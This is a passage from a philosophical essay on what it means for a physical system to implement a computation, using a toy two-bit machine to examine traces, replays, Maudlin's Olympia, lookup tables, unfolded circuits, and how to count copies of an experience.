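Oesterheld expects meaningless structures to get most of their probability from goals that are indifferent between all histories, and such goals don't affect the comparison. The stray block on our grid would probably be one of these structures. The blueprint is a less clear case. If a constructor is about to read it, somebody who wanted the effects of the finished machine would have a good reason to put the blueprint there, so the formula might assign the machine's goals to the blueprint before the machine exists.

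It is hard to check whether this happens, because the formula is incomputable, even for a simulated grid. Oesterheld also warns that trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total and that the infinite sum can depend on the order of its terms. The probability of choosing a structure for the sake of a goal also depends on a theory of rational choice, which is disputed.

Oesterheld credits comments by Brian Tomasik with leading him to make his approach systematic. Tomasik's own proposal, on the website Reducing Suffering, starts with a physical system p that someone has already picked out and considers every interpretation i that turns it into a computation c(p,i):

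value of p = the sum over all i of V(c(p,i)) × w(p,i)

V is the moral value of a computation, and the weights w add up to 1. Tomasik suggests giving more weight to interpretations that are simple, that pick out reliable transitions, and that would still have been correct with other inputs. To measure simplicity, he mentions using program length, much as Millhouse does, and halving the weight for each additional bit. An interpretation that needs 20 more bits than another gets about a millionth of the other's weight. On this approach, a rock can implement the two-bit machine to a tiny degree, and nobody has to decide exactly where implementation begins.

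Tomasik recognizes that the weights could favour the wrong computations. Nearly everything has a short interpretation as some very simple automaton, so simple computations might dominate the total. He tries to correct this by also giving more weight to interpretations that predict the details of the physical system. But with enough data, the best interpretation could then be the laws of physics. On our grid, the most plausible computation for every region would be the Game of Life itself, which is correct but doesn't help us find the two-bit machine. The lack of a unique answer doesn't greatly trouble Tomasik, because he doesn't think there is an objective fact about which computation a system implements, and he sees the choice of weights as partly ethical.

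### A computer without a location

Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* defines a physical computer as two partitions of the histories that the universe could have, without mentioning regions. The input partition has one class for each possible input. The output partition divides the histories by output, which consists of a question and an answer to it. For a run of the two-bit machine with four inputs, we could divide the histories into 16 input classes and then divide them again by the answer to "is x equal to 1 at time 4?". Inputs and outputs don't have to be states of any particular device, and Wolpert allows the entire universe to be the computer.

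He uses this definition to prove limits on prediction, including that nobody can build a computer that correctly predicts the future of every physical system before it happens. The definition's breadth helps here, because a limit that holds for all pairs of partitions holds for every device anyone could build.

Because Wolpert's definition is so broad, we also can't use it to separate the process in the grid from the stored description and the unrelated matter. We could choose partitions that depend on the glider loops, the blueprint, the stray block, or all of them together, and each choice would give a physical computer in Wolpert's sense.

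## Static descriptions, recordings and lookup tables

The two-bit machine's run from (0,0) with inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 consists of five states and five outputs. A printer can put them on paper, a projector can replay them, and an engineer can build devices that produce the same outputs without the machine's two memory cells. These objects range from ones that do almost nothing to ones that give the right output for every input, and this section covers them in that order.

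### A printed trace

A printed sheet of the run holds the marks for all five times at once, and no row causes the next. Changing the y in the second row from 1 to 0 leaves the third row as it was, whereas the same change in the chip would alter every later state. By the effect and role tests, the sheet is a stored description.

The trace is also an incomplete description of the machine, because the run never uses five of the rules. Each of those rules could lead to any of four states, so 4⁵ = 1,024 different machines would produce the same trace.

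Some people have nevertheless argued that a trace could have whatever the run had, including consciousness. The blog post *The conscious tape* poses a dilemma, which it leaves unresolved, for anyone who thinks that minds are computational. If consciousness is the result of a computation, only the result matters, and we can write it on a tape. Two representations contain the same information if an observer can translate each into the other. People who regard neurons and Tinkertoys as interchangeable for this reason seem to have no grounds for treating a motionless representation differently from a moving one. If consciousness is instead the process of computing, the method matters too. But the post claims that a purely computational analysis never attributes to one method an extra effect that another lacks, so this option abandons computationalism.

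One commenter thinks that a tape with only a final result, such as a chess move, contains too little to be conscious, but that a tape with the entire history of the computation contains enough. Another replies that a program's debugging log is not the program, but that a machine that replayed the log would reproduce the consciousness.

The dilemma depends on a narrow idea of computation. Mergesort and quicksort are different computations even though they give the same results, and a machine's table specifies what would follow each possible state, including states that never occurred in the run. The trace also fails the post's standard for having the same information, since nobody can tell from it which of 1,024 machines produced it. Printing the rules under the trace would fix that. The sheet would then describe the machine completely, and anyone who still denied that the sheet is a run would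 have to appeal to something other than information.

Douglas Hofstadter's dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* (1981) imagines a description of this more complete type. An enormous book has a page for each neuron in Einstein's brain, giving numbers for how the neuron responds to others and how its responses change with use. A reader who wants to talk to Einstein converts a spoken sentence into signals to the neurons of hearing, follows them from page to page, updates the numbers, and converts the signals to the mouth back into speech. The book contains the rules and a starting state but no record of the conversation. Most of the temptation to say that Einstein's mind is in the book comes from the conversation, which doesn't happen until a reader carries out these steps.

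A comment on *The conscious tape* points out that if a machine takes no input, its starting state and the number N determine its state after N steps. Someone who thinks that a description is enough to run a machine could therefore put the program text next to a counter, start the counter, and claim that the machine is running. Another commenter compares this to starting a stopwatch beside a comatose patient and declaring the patient well.

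### Scattered frames

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* reaches a similar conclusion to the tape argument, but in small steps. It starts with a mind and its surroundings simulated on a grid of cells, like the Game of Life but in three dimensions. The computer first calculates each frame from the one before and saves it to disk. The computer then loads the saved frames into memory in the same order and at the same speed, so its memory passes through exactly the same states. Next, nobody loads the frames from the disk. Finally, each frame goes onto its own disk, and the disks move apart until they are in different galaxies.

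The post tentatively accepts that the mind is conscious during the replay, but describes consciousness as very hard to accept for the motionless disk and hard to believe for the scattered disks. It doesn't identify a step where the consciousness should disappear. The frames were separate from the beginning, so it is unclear why putting more distance between them should matter.

A character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), which inspired these scenarios, accepts the last step. According to his "dust theory", the moments of a mind need no physical connection. If the right states exist anywhere, in any order, the mind experiences them as continuous.

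The two-bit machine shows what is wrong with this. Dust that contains many copies of each of the machine's four states contains the five-state sequence of our run, but it equally contains every other five-state sequence. Only 64 of the 1,024 possible sequences obey the machine's rules for some series of inputs, and nothing in the dust favours those 64 over the other 960. If minds assembled themselves in this way, we should expect most of them to find no lawful connection between one moment and the next, which is not what we experience.

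It is better to object to the step from calculation to replay. During calculation, each frame helps produce the next, but during replay the computer reads every frame from disk, so an error in one frame has no effect on the next. Moving the disks apart seems to make no further difference because replay has already removed the causal chain between frames.

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, answers a story by Arnold Zuboff in the same way. In the story, scientists cut the connections between a brain's neurons, fit each neuron with a cartridge that makes it fire exactly when it would have fired anyway, and scatter the neurons across the universe. Maudlin points out that when neuron A triggered neuron B in the original brain, B would not have fired without A, but with the cartridges B fires whatever A does. The scattered neurons therefore no longer carry out the brain's program,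 and a computational theory of mind doesn't imply that they have any experience.

On this view, slowness and distance alone do not disqualify a system. Maudlin imagines a computer that performs one step every 1,000 years and spends the other 999 disassembled. He finds it odd that such a machine could be conscious but sees no rational objection, since each state still leads to the next. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports a related question from Derek Shiller, who asks whether an experience would stretch over a pause of 1,000 years or skip it. Requiring a computation to run on a particular physical timescale could avoid both options, but most formal definitions of computation specify steps without specifying how long they take.

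### Films and replays

A film of the chip's indicator lights at least has events that happen in order, but it no longer matches the chip if the input changes. If the first input is 0 instead of 1, the chip goes through (0,0), (0,0), (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) and outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, while the film still shows 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.

The lights on a screen are also in the wrong place, because the lights on the original chip only displayed the cells' values. We can remove this difference by replaying the trace in the chip itself. Suppose a second device overrides the chip's wiring and sets the two cells at every tick to the values they had in the recorded run. The cells then have the same voltages at the same times as in that run.

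An intervention separates the two cases. We change y to 0 at time 1, and leave the inputs alone:

| Time | Input received | Chip running by its rules | Chip with the trace replayed in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 1 | 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| 2 | 1 | (0,0) | (1,0) |
| 3 | 1 | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| 4 | none | (1,1) | (0,1) |

Changing a value in the running chip affects the rest of the run as the computation's rules require, whereas in the replay the next recorded value replaces the changed one.

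*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* considers a more detailed recording. If a replay lacks something because it leaves out the calculation of each frame, we could also record the states of every transistor involved and replay them on a larger machine. But the added detail doesn't restore the missing dependence, because the recorded transistor states don't produce one another, just as the frames didn't.

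So a replay differs from a run in what would have happened under other conditions and in what caused each state. These differences usually occur together, so most people who deny that a recording computes don't need to say which one matters, but Maudlin devised a machine in which one difference occurs without the other.

### Olympia

Maudlin argues against the view that running the right program is enough for conscious experience. He attributes two principles to its supporters. The first is that for any experience, such as a toothache, there is some program and starting condition that would produce it in any machine that ran the program from that condition. The second is that nothing can have the experience unless it is carrying out a nontrivial computation. He adds the supervenience thesis, according to which an experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time.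 Placing an inert object near a conscious machine should therefore leave the experience unchanged if the object never interacts with the machine. He argues that the three principles contradict each other.

The argument begins with a machine called Klara that runs the right program. Klara could be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, with a row of water troughs for memory. A full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. He records which troughs Klara visits during the toothache and what it does to each. He then rearranges the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right. If Klara returns to a trough, he puts a second trough at the later place in the row and connects the two with a pipe, so their contents always match.

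A much simpler machine, an arm that travels along the row, can fill and empty the troughs as Klara did. Its movements don't depend on what the troughs contain, so it is only replaying a recording. Any computation it carries out is trivial, and the computationalist should say that the arm has no toothache.

Maudlin then adds the missing responses. He puts a float in each trough, set at the height it would have if the trough's contents matched those in the recorded run. For each step he adds a complete copy of Klara in the state Klara had reached at that point, held still by a block of wood between its gears. A chain connects each block to a float. If a trough has the wrong contents, its float moves and pulls out the block, and that copy of Klara takes over while the arm stops. He calls the whole apparatus Olympia.

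We can build a small Olympia for the two-bit machine that responds correctly to any inputs. A player displays the recorded states, and a detector compares each input with the recorded one. Four ordinary chips have their clocks stopped in states (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0), and a fifth is stopped in (0,1), ready to continue when the recording ends. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, only the player does anything. If the first input is 0, the detector starts the first chip, which produces the outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

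Olympia therefore has the responses that the arm lacked. By the computationalist's first principle, she has a toothache when she repeats the recorded run. But during that run the copies of Klara, the floats and the chains do not move. The only activity is the arm's, which we have just agreed is not enough for a toothache. By the supervenience thesis, the idle machinery cannot make the difference. So a computationalist has to give up one of the principles.

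Small changes make the problem worse. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each stopped copy. If a float now pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal. Olympia no longer has the right responses, so the toothache should stop, even though the metal touches nothing during the run. Or suppose the chains, which are never pulled, slowly rust until they would break if pulled. The toothache should disappear at the moment they become too weak.

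Maudlin argues that a difference in what a machine would do need not be a difference in its physical activity, and he uses a pinball table as an example. If we remove some pins that the ball never comes near, the ball follows exactly the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. Only the paths it would have taken from other starting points are different.

Maudlin also applies the argument to brains. Suppose a perfect recording shows the same neurons firing in the same pattern on two occasions, but after the first occasion somebody cut a connection that played no part in either. A computationalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious on the first occasion and not on the second. Maudlin sees no reason to believe this. According to the mailing-list post *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, Bruno Marchal had independently arrived at a similar argument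 in 1988, which he called the movie-graph argument.

### Removing the unused rules

Mark Bishop's 2002 rejoinder to Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion. Bishop assumes that a robot is conscious because of its program and considers one run with known inputs. He then removes, one at a time, the parts of the program that this run doesn't use. The robot behaves the same after each removal, and in the end its program is only a fixed series of states, like a clock. If the robot is still conscious, then so is anything that goes through a suitable series of states, which by Putnam's construction includes nearly everything. If it is not, removing something that the run never used must have ended its consciousness.

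Without its five unused rules, the two-bit machine can only cycle through (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), which makes it a clock with three readings.

But whether we can remove the unused rules depends on how the chip is built. It has no separate part for each of its eight rules. It has a wire that copies y into x, and a gate that computes XOR. The wire has to handle two cases and the gate four, and our short run uses all of them except the gate's response when x is 1 and the input is 0. Breaking that response removes two of the five unused rules. The other three depend entirely on responses that the run did use, so to remove them we would have to add a device that detected those combinations of state and input and interfered.

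Bishop's argument is therefore weaker against machines whose parts do the same small job many times. Over a long run, such a machine actually does most of what it would have done in other circumstances. The argument still has some force, because one case went unused and we could add the interfering device, which would be idle throughout the run, like the metal between the gears.

### Replies to Maudlin

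Chalmers can accept the result of both arguments. He holds that cognition requires the ability to go through different states in different circumstances, so a machine that has lost this ability may no longer have a mind, even if it doesn't need the ability at the time. On a day without smoke, a smoke alarm with no battery behaves like a working one, but it isn't protecting the house. Maudlin accepts that intelligence and understanding depend on abilities more than a toothache does. But he thinks the problem remains even for intelligence and understanding, because the position of some untouched pieces of metal would determine whether Olympia performed a particular task intelligently or stupidly.

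This reply implies that an idle object can make a difference to a present experience. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* cites Klein's argument against this, which is that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. In support of the idea, the paper notes that integrated information theory counts inactive elements as part of a conscious system, and that a zero in a neural network can carry information just as a one can. It also reports that Fekete and Edelman demand that anyone who thinks experience depends on what might have happened explain how.

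Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that Olympia is not computing when she repeats the recorded run, because the input to a computation must be an active cause of what the machine does. The contents of the troughs don't make the arm move, so Olympia fails this condition even though she would respond correctly to other contents. If he is right, the supervenience thesis and computationalism are compatible, because neither Olympia nor the arm is computing.

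Barnes has to accept that a machine can give correct answers to every possible input and still not be computing some of them. That seems reasonable for a machine that switches between a recording and a working computer. But his condition is less decisive if we change the two-bit version of Olympia so that the player waits at each tick until the detector signals that the input matches the record. The inputs are then active causes of every step, yet the player still only shows stored states, and the five chips are still idle. To exclude this device, Barnes's condition would need to specify how an input must cause the next state, not just that it does.

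In *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, Klein (2008) instead changes the definition of implementation. He proposes that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. On this account, extra structure that never comes into play is unnecessary, and a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 leaves one response of the chip's XOR gate unused, so a chip with that response broken would still run the two-bit machine on this input. Similarly, cutting an unused connection in a brain need not affect the experience.

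This resolves the puzzle about the metal and the rusting chains, but it makes recordings harder to exclude. If a machine doesn't have to respond correctly to other inputs, we need another reason why the arm isn't running Klara's program on the one input it handles. One natural reason is that the arm has the wrong dispositions even for that input. Its action on a trough depends on the arm's position, whereas Klara's depends on her state and the trough's contents. The definition then has to distinguish these dispositions without requiring correct responses to every input, a requirement Klein wants to avoid.

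Kanai and Ma offer a similar solution. They accept that counterfactuals matter, but only if the parts responsible for them are active in the actual run. In the chip, the cell for y is written and read at every tick, so the part that would carry the effects of a different value is already active. In Olympia, the copies of Klara would carry those effects, but they are idle. The condition therefore excludes both a replay, which has too few counterfactuals, and Olympia, whose counterfactuals depend on idle parts.

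Anyone who discounts a system's idle parts has to be careful about what counts as idle. An emulator keeps the two-bit machine's rules in a stored table, and our run never fetches five of the entries. If an unused entry is idle in the same way as a stopped copy of Klara, the emulator lacks most of the machine's rules. If the whole table counts as active because some entries are in use, then someone could call Olympia active because her arm is moving. The silent neurons in Maudlin's brain example raise the same question. How the condition applies depends on how we divide a system into parts. Olympia is an easy case only because her spare parts are large and clearly separate.

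Hardcastle argues in *Conscious Computations* that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations. She thinks a computational theory of consciousness is still possible once we separate the two. This fits Klein's proposal, since the steps a machine performs can be real even if it couldn't perform every step the algorithm might call for.

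Maudlin's argument allows that a brain made of silicon or water pipes could be conscious, and even that a certain computational structure could be necessary for a mind. He denies only that the structure is sufficient. In his view, the physical activity itself must also directly support the counterfactuals. This is close to what Kanai and Ma require, so he faces much the same problem of saying which parts are active.

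### Lookup tables

Unlike a replay, a lookup table responds correctly to every input up to some limit, and it does so without Olympia's idle copies. It records the inputs so far, finds the matching entry and gives the stored output. To give the two-bit machine's output after 20 ticks, it needs an entry for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible input histories.

Ned Block described the best-known lookup table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He wanted to refute the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is finite, so in principle a large team could list them all and keep only those in which the machine's side is sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that remark and types the reply. After each later remark, it finds one that begins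 with everything typed so far and types the next reply. The machine could talk as well as a person for an hour, but Block concluded that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

No such machine could exist. Even for a device with one input bit per tick, a table for 300 ticks would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument doesn't depend on whether the machine could be built, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But because the table would have to be so large, we can be sure that a system that talks sensibly for an hour isn't looking up whole conversations.

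People who think that equal outputs are enough for an equal mind have to accept Block's machine. So, in one sense, do supporters of canonical functionalism, an earlier theory by Kanai and Ma. It identifies a system's states by the outputs they would lead to under every possible series of later inputs, and calls the result the system's canonical structure. After 20 ticks, the table could hold any of over a million lists of inputs, but the two-bit machine has only four states. Each state corresponds to 262,144 lists, all of which would lead to the same outputs from then on. If we treat each such group of lists as one state, the table has the same canonical structure as the machine, provided the table is large enough for any history.

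Kanai and Ma now think that this is too generous for a theory of consciousness. They still group states by their consequences, but they also count the consequences of interfering with the system's internal parts, and they include the behaviour of those parts as well as the final output. In the two-bit machine, we can set x to 1 and see what happens to y. We can't do this with the table, because although we can change its list of inputs, the list has an entry for every past tick and none for x or y. Someone could define x as "the parity of every second input", but the calculation would then be part of the definition, and x would not refer to a part of the table unless the table's own workings used this parity.

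The table computes the same function as the machine by a different method. It is less clear whether the table runs an algorithm at all. Looking up an entry is a simple algorithm, and someone must have worked out the stored outputs. If an engineer filled the table by running the two-bit machine on every possible history, the machine ran over a million times before anyone used the table.

Using a lookup table does not by itself disqualify a system. The emulator in the previous section looks up every next state in a table of eight entries. A table of 16 entries could take the current state and the next two inputs and give the state two ticks later. Jumping four ticks at a time would need 64 entries, and jumping 20 would need 4,194,304. As the jumps get longer, the device passes through fewer of the machine's states, until it goes directly from the start to the end. Only the eight-entry version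 qualifies if an instance has to match the machine tick by tick. But if an instance can skip states, there is no obvious jump length at which it stops qualifying.

### A circuit without loops

The two-bit machine contains a loop, because its cells determine their own later values. An engineer can remove the loop by building a new pair of cells for every tick. Kanai and Ma describe this construction, which computer scientists call unfolding. For our run, the circuit has ten cells, x₀ and y₀ through x₄ and y₄. x₁ receives the value of y₀, y₁ receives the XOR of x₀ and the first input, and each later pair follows the same pattern. Each cell receives a value once and keeps it.

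Like a lookup table, this circuit gives the right outputs for any four inputs, but it gets them by the machine's own steps. It also grows much more slowly than a table as the number of ticks increases. For 20 ticks, the circuit needs 42 cells and 20 XOR gates, while the table needs over a million entries. At the end of a four-input run, the circuit's ten cells hold all five states, forming a trace of the run.

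Setting y₁ to 0 has the same effect on the later outputs as changing y at time 1 in the chip. Kanai and Ma find that the two systems differ under lasting interventions. In the chip, we can hold y at 0 by clamping one cell, which affects every later output. In the unfolded circuit, no single cell carries y throughout, so we have to clamp y₁, y₂, y₃ and y₄ separately to get the same effect. Kanai and Ma conclude that the chip and the circuit have different internal structures even though they give the same outputs for every input.

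Their comparison also includes a boundary table, which stores an output for every input history, and a trace player, which stores the outputs of one run:

| Device | Right outputs for the recorded inputs | Right outputs for other inputs | Separate values of x and y | One part that carries y throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine (the chip) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unfolded circuit | Yes | Yes, up to its length | Yes, in new cells at each tick | No |
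| Boundary table | Yes | Yes, up to its size | No | No |
| Trace player | Yes | No | No | No |

The unfolded circuit lacks a persistent part, and whether that disqualifies it depends on what we require of an instance. Modern computers move data around in memory, and few people think that a computation stops when a value gets a new address. The circuit can be an instance of the two-bit machine for four ticks if we allow y to move, but not if the computation must involve a part that affects its own later states. Kanai and Ma leave the question of whether such a part matters to theories of consciousness.

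According to integrated information theory, a circuit without loops has no integrated information and so isn't conscious, whatever it does. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes three systems that show how much the theory's results depend on wiring. Each has three on-off units and counts eight input signals before giving an output. All three also go from one overall state to the next in the same pattern, but their units are connected differently. Under the theory, one system has a rich structure, another has a simpler structure, and the third divides into two smaller systems.

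In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues object to theories of this type. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and how they behave. Any system with loops can be unfolded into one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited time. The unfolded version of a person would therefore report and behave in the same way. If a theory implies that the person is conscious and the unfolded version is not, no experiment based on reports can support this part of the theory. Brain scans would show a difference, but we can't assume that it matters to consciousness, because that is what the theory was supposed to establish. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories based on causal structure are either false or untestable.

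Kanai and Ma answer that unfolding preserves only a system's inputs and outputs, while their theory also compares how systems respond to internal interventions. This would rebut a claim that the systems are the same, but Doerig and colleagues already knew that the wiring was different. They were asking how anyone could learn that this difference matters.

Supporters of causal theories can reply that we shouldn't test every consequence of a theory separately. Researchers could compare a theory with the reports of ordinary people, whose brains change in known ways during sleep, anaesthesia and injury, and then apply it to systems whose reports they don't trust. If this isn't allowed, the unfolding argument proves more than intended. Block's table would give the same reports as a person, so we could never have evidence that it lacks a mind, and the same objection would apply to any theory that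 depends on more than inputs and outputs. Someone who uses the argument against integrated information theory should therefore be equally unsure whether the table has a mind. Extending a theory from brains to circuits is still a large step, because all the evidence we could use to check it comes from brains.

### A person with pen and paper

Anyone can run the two-bit machine with a pencil by writing down the state, looking at the next input, working out the new x and y, and writing them below. The finished page is identical to the printed trace, but each line depended on the one before it while the person was working. If somebody had changed a 1 to a 0 halfway through, the later lines would have been different. Someone who copied the page from a printed trace would have written the same marks without running the machine.

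In principle, people could do the same with much larger programs. The website Computational Functionalism Debate uses this as an argument against conscious computers, and Vasco has reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a program is conscious when a computer runs it, the argument goes, it should also be conscious when somebody works through it by hand. A thousand years of calculation could then produce one second of experience, located somewhere in a system of paper. The website concedes that people who think computers can be conscious could accept this, but asks them not to reject other theories for being equally strange. It adds that they could require a computation to be sufficiently concentrated in space and time, but that this would be hard to justify.

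In the discussion, a commenter, Toby, replies that a brain obeys the laws of physics, so a sufficiently patient person could simulate it on paper, and the simulation would express all of the brain's opinions. He finds it stranger to deny that the simulation would be a conscious person than to accept it. Vasco answers that simulating a brain would take infinite resources if the universe is continuous, and otherwise perhaps 10¹⁰¹ bits, one for each of the smallest meaningful volumes in a brain. Toby replies that the original argument also ignored practical limits. He doubts the simulation would need infinite time or memory, since a large enough discrete approximation could probably be as accurate as anyone wanted.

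Vasco also distinguishes a system's algorithm from its outputs, regardless of the system's size. He thinks that consciousness depends on the algorithm and its physical implementation, and that a huge lookup table would have practically none. In his view, pen and paper can reproduce a digital computer's algorithm but only a human's outputs, so he can deny that paper or computers are conscious without denying that people are. But a person simulating a brain on paper would calculate how each neuron affects the others instead of looking up the brain's outputs, which preserves many of the brain's internal steps. Vasco needs a reason to think none of these steps belong to the algorithm that matters for consciousness.

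Maudlin's discussion of Searle's Chinese room suggests why the person doing the arithmetic wouldn't notice the other mind. In Searle's example, a man follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it. If the rules were instead for a program that produces toothaches, Maudlin says, nobody would expect the man's own tooth to hurt. Any pain would belong to a separate subject, whose experience depended on the man's activity but was not part of his own experience. The same would be true of the reader of Einstein's book.

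The paper can resemble either the chip or the unfolded circuit. If the person keeps two squares on the page, and erases and rewrites them at each tick, x and y each have one place, as in the chip. If the person writes each state on a new line, the variables use new places every time, as in the unfolded circuit. It is hard to believe that using an eraser determines whether somebody has run the two-bit machine, even though Kanai and Ma's test would separate the two circuits. More plausibly, the variable y can be "whatever is on the latest line", because the person looks there at each tick and the next line depends on what they find.

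## Counting copies

People who agree on which systems run a computation can still disagree about how many runs there are. Two chips that start together in state (0,0) and receive the same inputs, 1, 0, 1, 1, are two instances if we count pieces of silicon and one if we count sequences of states. For a two-bit machine, we could choose either answer by convention. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks the same question about brains and argues that convention can't settle it.

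### Two experiences or one

Suppose two brains are identical down to the last atom, and each would have a certain experience if the other didn't exist. Duplication, as Bostrom calls it, is the thesis that the brains have two experiences that feel exactly alike, while Unification is the thesis that they share one. He sets aside whether there are one or two persons, since someone might hold that one person can have two identical experiences at once.

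Bostrom defends Duplication by pointing to the consequences of Unification. Suppose somebody is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so there seems to be no reason not to make it. The consequences are worse if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks is quite likely. Chance processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, each possible pain would therefore exist exactly once, and nobody could cause or prevent any pain.

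Another argument concerns evidence. Astronomers measure the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, a few observers will get a reading of 3.1 because of some error. If the true temperature is 2.7, far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1, and Bostrom uses this difference in frequency to explain why our own reading is evidence. Under Unification, the accurate and misleading experiences each occur only once, so the difference disappears.

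Unification also makes our experiences depend on distant events. Your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it enters states that have already occurred in another galaxy.

In a 2008 mailing-list discussion of the paper, Bruno called the ethical argument "wishful thinking" because ethics survives even if every experience occurs, as long as some histories are rarer than others. This reply would also rescue the argument from evidence. If the number of brains determined how common a history is, copying a brain in pain would make that pain more common, and Bruno would mostly agree with Bostrom. Bruno instead derives the frequencies from an infinite collection of computations, so he needs a way to measure how common each history is in that collection.

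Arnold Zuboff, whose thought experiment about scattered neurons Maudlin discussed, was the only defender of Unification Bostrom found in print. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical inputs. Surgeons exchange matching pieces until all the matter has changed ends. Zuboff argues that if you were one of these brains, you would end up at the other end without having moved at any point, so you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom answers that at every moment there are two lumps of brain matter and an experience for each. The number of experiences is the same whether we say that the brains have changed places or exchanged their matter.

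### Splitting a computer

If copying a brain adds an experience, we should be able to say when the new experience appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Where Physics Meets Experience* (2008) describes the Ebborians, whose brains are flat like sheets of paper. An Ebborian reproduces by splitting through its thickness into two thinner sheets, and each half of the brain keeps working throughout.

Bostrom considers a similar case. He assumes that a suitable program would be conscious, and that it runs with a simulated environment on a computer made of copper wires.

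1. Signals pass along the wires as usual.
2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through each wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We put a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the halves far apart.

The process ends with two computers running in sync. An imaginary plane can't turn one computer into two, and moving the halves apart only separates things that already worked independently, so Bostrom places the change at step 3. Before that step, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent current around through the lower half, whereas afterward the halves could respond differently to different inputs. He concludes that something like counterfactual dependence determines where one mind ends and another begins.

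This gives us a usable test, which counts two runs as separate if we could change the state of one without changing the other. The two chips pass, since changing y in one has no effect on the other. But Maudlin's argument reveals a problem with the test. No current crossed the plane before step 3, so the insulation blocks nothing and the electrons move as they did before. Anyone who denies that a piece of metal hanging untouched between Olympia's gears could end a toothache should be just as reluctant to accept that an idle sheet of insulation could create a second toothache.

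### Redundant hardware

Some aircraft computers use three modules that do the same work and a voting circuit that passes on the majority result. Suppose three modules run the two-bit machine and the circuit corrects their cells at every tick. If we change y in module 2 at time 1, the circuit restores it before the next tick and the run continues as usual.

Now suppose the modules vote only at time 4. After the same change, module 2 goes through (0,0), (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), while the other two go through (0,1), (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1). The vote discards module 2's result, but module 2 ran separately for three ticks. So the modules count as one instance if they vote at every tick and as three if they vote only at the end, even though the voting circuit never changes anything in a run without faults.

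Bostrom's discussion of parallel circuits supports this. If we double every logic gate but join each pair's outputs before the next gate, only tiny steps are duplicated, and a single gate is too simple to have an experience. If we let longer stretches run in parallel before they join, a stretch is eventually large and long enough to produce an experience by itself, and part of the stream of experience then exists twice. Bostrom can identify these cases without a new criterion by asking whether the duplicated part would have produced an experience if it had existed alone.

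### Overlapping instances

If every collection of matter that meets the conditions for running a computation is a separate instance, we count far more instances than we would expect. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, shows this and uses it against functionalism. His construction, applied to the two chips, gives a third machine whose x is 0 when both chips have x = 0 and 1 when both have x = 1, and whose y is defined in the same way. If the chips disagree, we call the machine's state broken. This pair machine has the same four working states as each chip and follows the same eight rules, provided that we always change matching cells together. So there are three instances where we expected two. With ten chips, every non-empty selection of chips qualifies, so there are 1,023 instances.

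A functionalist could object that the pair contains two complete machines and is therefore not a third. Pruss replies that one mind can contain another. He imagines replacing a tiny part of someone's brain with a miniature person who does that part's job and thinks about other things in his spare time. The brain's owner would presumably still have a mind. We also can't dismiss the pair as a system with a spare, because damage to either chip puts the pair in its broken state. If the chips seem too unconnected to form one system, we can tie their inputs and outputs together, or add an observer, whom Pruss calls Black, who would blow up both chips if they ever diverged, which they never do. Pruss concludes that functionalists must count three minds or, if being part of a larger system disqualifies the smaller ones, only one, and he regards both answers as absurd.

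The test of separate change suggests a solution that neither Pruss nor Bostrom discusses, which is to count the largest number of instances whose states we could set independently. We can set the two chips independently, but setting both also sets the state of the pair, so the count is two. Ten chips likewise count as ten.

A brain raises the same problem without any copying. If it would think the same thoughts without one particular neuron, then the whole brain and the brain minus that neuron both seem to run the same mind. If ten neurons are expendable in any combination, one skull contains 1,024 such systems. We cannot change what one of them is thinking without changing what the others are thinking, so by the same rule they count once.

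Functionalists who use this rule have to give up the claim, found in Pruss's definition, that a system with the right organization is a mind whatever else exists. This is because whether a system adds to the count under the rule depends partly on what it overlaps.

### Pauses and moves

Suppose a chip runs to time 2, someone saves its state (1,0), and a second chip in another city loads that state a year later and receives the remaining inputs. Each state still depends on the one before it, through the saved copy, so there is one run in two places. If the original chip also resumes, there is one instance up to time 2 and two afterwards. Together they pass through seven states, whereas two complete runs would pass through ten.

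Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, cites Peter Unger's view that people survive only if the physical basis of their core mental abilities does, along with a related view from Barry Dainton and Tim Bayne about the capacity for consciousness. If such a view applies to programs, loading a mind into a second computer may create a new individual even though the computation continues, which would explain why counting runs and counting persons can give different totals.

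### Fractions of an experience

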